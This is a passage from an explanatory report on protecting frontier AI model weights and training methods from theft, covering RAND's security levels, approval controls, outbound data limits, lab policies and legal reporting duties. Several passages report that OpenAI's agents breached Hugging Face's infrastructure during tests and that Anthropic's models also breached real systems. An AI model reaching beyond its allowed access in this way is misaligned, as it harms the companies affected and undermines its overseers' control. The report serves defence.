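| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access only for relevant groups of staff, access logs, a second login factor |
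| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, a check on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | A few central stores, no direct reading of the files, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
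| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND asked its experts how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker, and generally put the defence against each method in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use it. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for state hackers. A company could therefore be well protected against criminals without having considered those eight.

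The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND offers the levels as a guide to what a given amount of security is likely to achieve, not as a standard for certifying companies.

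The scale measures attackers by their people, time and money, which fits AI agents poorly. According to RAND, a previously unknown software flaw sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found several such flaws at two companies within days, without a team of specialists directing them. A laboratory that chooses its security level based on who has the people, time and money to attack may now choose one that is too low.

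AI companies have since used RAND's levels in their own policies. Anthropic refers to SL4 in its current policy, and Google DeepMind used the levels in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how well developers should protect weights. RAND has extended the scheme to also cover the know-how behind the weights.

### When a thief has one employee's login

Noor, the invented developer from the first section, had no permission to read the weights, which limited the damage when her keys leaked. Suppose an outsider obtains the password and login session of her colleague Tomas, who works with the weights every day.

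Requiring a physical object at login should stop a thief from using a stolen password. At SL2, RAND asks for a security key, a small device that proves it is present without revealing the secret stored inside it. Codes sent by text message are weaker, and RAND cites a phishing service that rents for $400 a month and can defeat a second login factor.

A thief with a stolen session can still get past that check, so RAND recommends that staff use the device again for every sensitive action, or at least when a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since their last login.

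Build pipelines and the servers that run a model have their own credentials, but a program cannot touch a security key to confirm a login. In the Mandiant case, the intruder gained administrator rights through a pipeline's identity. Laboratories have to protect these accounts mainly by limiting what they can do. For example, a server that answers customers' questions needs to run the model but does not need permission to copy its files elsewhere.

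#### Separate permissions and few copies

Tomas's permissions should not let him download the weights either. At SL3, RAND recommends preventing even authorised staff from reading the weight files directly. Most would use a program that takes in text and returns the model's answer, or one that lets them train the model further without seeing its weights. Those who need to run their own code on the weights would do so on a system that limits how much data can leave, or on an isolated network.

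RAND suggests giving at most 100 people output-limited access, 50 access to the isolated network and 20 permission to make copies. Nobody would have permanent access, and outside services would have no access. A thief with Tomas's login might then be able to use the model or disrupt an experiment, but could not simply download the files.

These restrictions make research harder. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, break the rule by giving full access to the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

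A forgotten copy on an ordinary server would defeat all these controls. At SL2, RAND asks companies to prevent such copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, it allows only a small number of central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees cannot create another. Copies are hard to track in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI needed more than a week to find every running copy of one model family.

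#### Approval by a second person

Tomas may have a legitimate reason to copy the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. At least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code, so a thief with one stolen login cannot rewrite the program that protects the weights. RAND stresses that there must be no way to skip this approval, such as an option to force a change through.

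At SL4, such a change also has to wait, for example at least 24 hours. Otherwise, a thief who controls several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

Approval worked poorly for coding agents because users see so many requests that they stop reading them. Requests to copy a complete model should be rare, so an approver has more reason to look closely. Code changes are much more frequent, so approvers could stop reading those requests too.

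RAND is particularly worried about emergency accounts, which give a few people in administration, operations or the legal department access to almost everything. An attacker who steals one of these logins can bypass many of the other controls, and some account holders have little technical training. Even a laboratory that gives ordinary researchers narrow permissions still has to check who can override them.

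#### Layers that do not share a key

At SL3, RAND asks for two independent layers of security, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Two layers are not independent if the same administrator's credential unlocks both, even if they are separate products. Hugging Face had this weakness because one shared credential gave administrator access to several of its clusters.

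The experts in RAND's report agreed most strongly on good basic security infrastructure and confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside special hardware even while a program uses it. The hardware would create the decryption key for the weights and never release it, so an administrator's password would not unlock the files. It would run only approved code, which could output the model's answers but not the weights. When RAND published the report, confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attacks.

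### How much time an outbound limit buys

A limit on outgoing data helps protect model weights even if a thief has got past the login and permissions. It works better for weights than for keys because weights are much larger. If a laboratory stores a one-terabyte model in an environment that lets out at most one megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

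| What leaves | Size | Time at one megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| A key | 100 bytes | 0.0001 seconds |
| The largest file that OpenAI's agents are reported to have taken from Hugging Face | 731 megabytes | 12 minutes |
| The internal code that TeamPCP advertised as Mistral's | 5 gigabytes | 83 minutes |
| The invented model's weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |

The calculation assumes that the thief needs the complete file and uses the whole allowance day and night, with nobody else using any of it. It also assumes that the limit applies to all outgoing traffic combined. RAND advises treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size. With a tenfold margin, the laboratory should plan on having about 28 hours instead of 11.6 days.

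Whether a limit on outgoing data is enough depends on how quickly someone notices the theft and responds. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its test runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the model, could leave under the hypothetical limit. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, long enough for about a fifth of the model to leave. CrowdSec learned of its stolen code after almost four months, long enough for ten complete copies of the model to leave.

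RAND proposes much lower limits, which would prevent a theft, not just slow it down. At SL4, the total data leaving in a year must stay below a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, and a complete copy would take 20 years. The hardware has to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more, so that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot raise it.

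#### Why the limit has to cover every copy

The 11.6 days apply only if no other copy of the weights has a faster connection. If a second copy is on a research network that allows one gigabyte per second, a thief can copy out the same terabyte in about 17 minutes. The laboratory therefore needs to know where all its copies are before it can rely on the limit.

The laboratory also has to limit the combined traffic of all connections. Ten connections, each limited to one megabyte per second, could together transfer a one-terabyte model in 28 hours. Allowances for individual researchers add up in the same way. In one example, RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Used in full, those quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the same model, although the same passage gives 1% a year as an example of a safe total. A laboratory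 should therefore set the total first, then divide it among its researchers.

#### The cost to ordinary use

RAND's experts argued heatedly about outbound limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought laboratories could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others said the limits were ineffective and would cause severe disruption.

A public service that sends 200 bytes of text per second to each of a million people has to send out 200 megabytes per second, so a limit of one megabyte per second would block almost all of it. A research computer that returns a few charts a day could work within a much lower limit. The production servers need other protection as well, such as a program that can return only the model's answers.

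A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to protect credentials, because a key can leave in a fraction of a second under any limit that still allows useful work.

### What the laboratories say they have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail about protecting model weights. In May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4, it introduced a set of protections called the ASL-3 standard. The standard's more than 100 security controls include requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers, and checking changes to systems more strictly.

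Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound data. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual data use suggests that someone is taking the weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to finish before being noticed. It did not publish the limits. The company reported that setting them also improved staff's ability to detect attacks, because they had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

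The controls mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, and against state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded insiders whom a state had recruited or compromised, and sophisticated insiders, including people who could get access to the systems that process the weights.

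With that exclusion, ASL-3 at Tomas's employer would cover a criminal who stole Tomas's login, but not Tomas himself if he decided to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent despite their similar names.

#### Anthropic's plans for stronger attackers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models reach certain capabilities. These include replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams.

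Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern about pausing development, but a weaker reason for leaving weights less protected, because a thief who steals Anthropic's weights gets its model regardless of what competitors have done.

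In its plans as of May 2026, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, to make its weights and training systems harder to attack. It also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models could reach the point at which Anthropic recommends SL4 some months before it completes the improvements.

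Anthropic is also studying more unusual ideas, including a mock-up of a secure research environment. It postponed the first phase of this work from May to September 2026 to focus on the general improvements. Early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. RAND's SL5 relies heavily on such networks. Weights outside production would be stored on an isolated network, and several people would have to approve any data that left it.

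#### OpenAI after July

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July attack. In August it said it was also tightening access to weights more generally, but it gave few details. Its new network controls follow the same principle as RAND's independent layers: they are meant to stop a single compromised program or supporting service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its own models continually attack these controls.

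When one of its most severe alerts about a model's behaviour is raised, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the call that the alert is false. Under the hypothetical outbound limit, less than 0.2% of a one-terabyte model could leave in that time. The deadline helps only if the monitoring raises an alert.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research workloads were still paused in mid-August until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was also on hold. These delays suggest OpenAI took the problem seriously, but also that much of its research had been running without the protection it now considers necessary.

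OpenAI's August statement concentrates on the threat from the company's own models, which RAND's five classes did not include. It does not specify which human attackers its protection of weights should withstand. Anthropic also has reason to worry about its own models. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found they had also breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's July policy includes plans to monitor AI systems as well as employees for signs of misconduct.

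Anthropic's announcement of ASL-3 and OpenAI's August statement are the companies' own descriptions of their defences, and neither gives the results of an exercise in which a team tried to steal the weights. RAND recommends such exercises at SL4, with people and software repeatedly trying to get data out of the protected environment. The results would be better evidence than a count of controls, though a laboratory might have to keep some details secret.

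### What stolen code can cost when the weights stay safe

Attackers can steal much of what a laboratory knows about making its weights without getting the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model design, a better way to prepare training data or a method of running a model faster. Much of this is written down in code repositories, which attackers entered in several of the earlier cases.

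Knowledge of a laboratory's unpublished training methods can save a competitor a great deal of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory's methods are one year ahead of a competitor's, and the competitor would need $90 million of computing to train a certain model. With the stolen methods, it might need only about $30 million. A real theft would rarely yield a full year's progress in a usable form.

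A thief who steals a model's weights can run it immediately on suitable hardware. Stealing training methods instead would still leave the thief needing computing power, data and skilled engineers to train a model, but the thief could reuse the methods for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A thief who had obtained this method before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

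A thief without those resources might sell the methods to someone who has them. The methods also lose value once other researchers discover them, which may take weeks or years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate what any particular theft would cost or say whether wider knowledge of a given technique would be good or bad for society.

#### Why methods are harder to protect

Weights can stay on a few servers, but researchers need to read, discuss and change the code that produces them. Some valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, so an employee can give them away in conversation. Limiting outbound data does little to protect code, since a thief could copy out even five gigabytes of it in under an hour and a half at the hypothetical rate.

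Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights, including six they added for this purpose. Twenty experts helped to assess the threats and defences. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed credentials, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. These methods rely mainly on defenders' mistakes and need little technical skill. The theft of OpenAI's repository credentials began with a compromised package, although the campaign behind it was more sophisticated than RAND expects of amateurs.

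The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single employee or stolen login can reveal all of it. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company defines formal compartments and controls access to them through its login systems. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The upper levels would slow research considerably, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

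Coding agents weaken this division when they can read a company's whole codebase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant may show a user material from a compartment the user isn't allowed to enter. At their fourth level, they would ban AI coding assistants that do not run locally. At a laboratory where agents do much of the programming, each agent's permissions should therefore be no broader than those of the person using it.

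A company may choose different security levels for its weights and its methods, for example SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the methods. That can make sense if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But stolen code may help a competitor for longer than any single model would.

### Legal duties and stolen credentials

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. The law does not prescribe an outbound limit or one of RAND's security levels. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, falls under this duty if it results in death or bodily injury. A stolen credential alone would not meet that condition,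 nor would a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it.

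The code leaves more room for judgement about credentials than SB 53 does. If a company revoked a stolen token before anyone used it, the incident would probably not count as a serious breach. If someone had used the token to enter the systems that hold the weights, the company would have a much stronger reason to report it, even before knowing whether any files had been taken. The company would need reliable access logs and a current list of what each credential gives access to in order to tell the two situations apart within five days.
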